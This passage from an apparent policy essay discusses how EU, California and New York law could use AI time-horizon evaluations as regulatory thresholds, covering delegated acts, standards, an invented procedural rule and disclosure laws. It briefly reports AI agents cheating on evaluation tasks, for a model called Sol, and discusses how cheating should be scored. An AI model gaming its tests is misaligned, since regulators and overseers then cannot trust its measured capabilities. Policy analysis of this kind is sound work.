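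The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the compute threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the model's size, training data and number of users, along with benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities. The annex mentions autonomy and the tools a model can use, so a time horizon would fit easily among these criteria. Because the annex sets no score for any evaluation, the Commission could treat a long horizon as one reason to examine a model without having to defend an exact number of hours.

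If the Commission did want a numerical threshold, it could add one by delegated act. Parliament and the Council would then have three months to object, and either could extend the period by another three. At METR's long-run rate, the leading models' horizons would nearly double in six months, and drafting the act would take additional time. A threshold set at the leading models' horizon when drafting began might cover most new frontier models by the time it applied.

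A relative threshold would avoid this. The European Union defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, so the definition changes as those models improve. A law could similarly cover any model with at least half the horizon of the leading one. The threshold would be 12 hours if the leading model had a horizon of 24 hours, and would rise to 48 if the leading model reached 96. But a model with a 20-hour horizon would then lose its safeguards without becoming any less dangerous. Relative thresholds are therefore better for choosing which models to examine than for deciding which are safe.

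### Technical standards and the Code

A harmonised standard would give providers more certainty. The Commission requests one from the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, whose committees draft the text. As Bisconti and Galisai explain, an annex links each requirement to the legal provision it supports, and independent consultants check those links. The national standards bodies then comment and vote. The standard takes full legal effect only when the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. A provider that follows it no longer has to defend its own method in detail, because the authorities have already examined the shared method.

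This works best for parts of an evaluation that last. A standard could contain METR's formula, a method for calculating an interval and a template for reporting token budgets. It could also require providers to decide in advance which changes to a model require a new evaluation, as Bisconti and Galisai propose for AI standards in general. A list of tasks or a threshold in hours would probably be obsolete before the standard was put to a vote.

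If no suitable standard exists, the Commission can adopt a common specification, a set of technical requirements that providers can follow to comply. This option gives the Commission more control over the timing, though it would still need technical experts and the agreement of a committee of member states.

Revising the Code of Practice would probably be quicker still. Under the Act, the AI Office is to encourage and facilitate the Code's review and adaptation, and a revised Code could set out detailed reporting rules without a new law. But the Code binds only its signatories. The Commission can extend it beyond them by passing an implementing act that gives it general validity throughout the EU, though this would take longer.

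### What industrial emissions law does

For decades, the EU has updated its technical requirements for factories. Under the Industrial Emissions Directive, the Commission brings together member states, companies and environmental groups to collect data from real plants and compare ways of reducing pollution. The result is a long reference document on the best available techniques for an industry such as glass or steel. The Commission then adopts the document's main conclusions as a separate, binding decision.

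These conclusions usually give a range of emission levels that plants can achieve with the best techniques, and the conditions for measuring them. For a chimney, the conditions might include the oxygen content of the gas and the period over which the operator averages the readings. The local authority must normally set a plant's limits so that its emissions stay within the range. An operator can get an exception if the cost would be disproportionate to the environmental benefit. Existing plants have about four years to adapt. The documents also describe promising techniques that aren't ready for general use.

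An AI version could combine a long technical document on evaluations with a short binding decision. The document would explain scaffolds, token budgets and known errors, while the decision would set the reporting requirements and perhaps a range of hours for a named suite. Providers and regulators would know which version applied because a public authority would have adopted it and announced the change. New suites such as TH2 could be listed as promising methods until outsiders had checked them.

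The timetable would have to be much shorter. The Directive aims for a revision every eight years, and a horizon that doubled every 196 days would grow about 30,000-fold in that time. The trend is unlikely to last that long, but at this rate the horizon would grow 3.6-fold even between annual revisions. There are also far fewer frontier developers than factories, so a working group would depend on information from a handful of rivals, each with an interest in tests that suit its own models. It would therefore need independent evaluators with their own data.

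### A rule about procedure

A law could leave the choice of suite open and regulate how the provider tests the model. An invented rule might require the following before release:

1. The provider tests the agent in a scaffold at least as capable as its own product, and reports how much the last doubling of the token budget improved the result.
2. Two people review each suspicious run, and the provider reports the horizon under all three ways of scoring cheating.
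3. The provider names the suite and version, publishes the interval, and reports any later correction within two weeks.
4. Extra safeguards apply unless this evidence, together with other tests, shows that the horizon is below 12 hours. The regulator decides disputed cases.

Opus 4.6 would start with the safeguards because the first estimate for it was about 14.5 hours. Anthropic would report the correction in March, but the safeguards would stay in place and the disputed minute would no longer matter, because a result of 11 hours 59 minutes with an upper end of 66 hours doesn't show that the model is below the line. The company could argue that METR's result on private tasks alone was only about seven hours, and the regulator would have to decide how much weight to give that result.

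For Sol, the provider would have to disclose all three estimates, so it couldn't choose the scoring rule that exempts the model. The gap between 11.3 and over 270 hours would make the result inconclusive, and the safeguards would apply until the provider had better evidence. METR's view, which it based on other evidence, was that Sol wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art, and the regulator would still have to assess that view. The regulator might also decide that so much cheating justifies separate safeguards, whatever the time horizon.

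Procedural duties also make some failures easy to identify. In its review of the first year, Anthropic found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers. An auditor could check both from the records. It is harder to establish whether the omissions mattered. Anthropic judged that they posed minimal risk.

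A provider could still follow every step with a poorly chosen suite. Anthropic acknowledges a related weakness in version 3.0 of its policy, which is that developers who must argue that a model is safe may have very different ideas of a good argument. The company thinks outside bodies should ultimately judge these arguments. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission, in specified circumstances, evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A procedural rule would need this power, because a regulator that only reads the provider's reports may not notice that the tasks were too easy.

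By late 2026, providers could show a horizon below 12 hours for only a few leading models, so the invented rule would require safeguards for nearly all of them. The threshold would then do little to distinguish between them. If the legislature wants such broad coverage, it would be simpler to require the safeguards for every leading model and let providers apply for an exemption.

### California and New York

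California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, rely mainly on disclosure. Neither names a task suite or a time horizon.

SB 53 places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, how they reduce the risk and how they use outside evaluators. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and the results. They must review the framework at least once a year and publicly justify material changes within 30 days.

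A developer could put the 12-hour rule in its framework under California's SB 53, and the state could penalise it for ignoring the rule. But the developer could raise the threshold to 24 hours if it published its reasons. The law makes such a change public but sets no test for whether it was justified. Anthropic keeps its SB 53 framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so California can't automatically enforce a commitment in the policy.

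The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further on evaluations and would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them. After negotiations with the governor, the state moved the law much closer to California's. The revised law keeps a shorter deadline for reporting serious safety incidents (72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days) and gives oversight to a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

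Article 55 sets a stricter standard for the evaluation itself than SB 53 does. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". On the German scale, industry consensus is closest to the generally accepted rules, the lowest step. A developer could therefore comply with SB 53 by candidly describing a test that the EU would consider out of date, but relying on that test could still breach Article 55.
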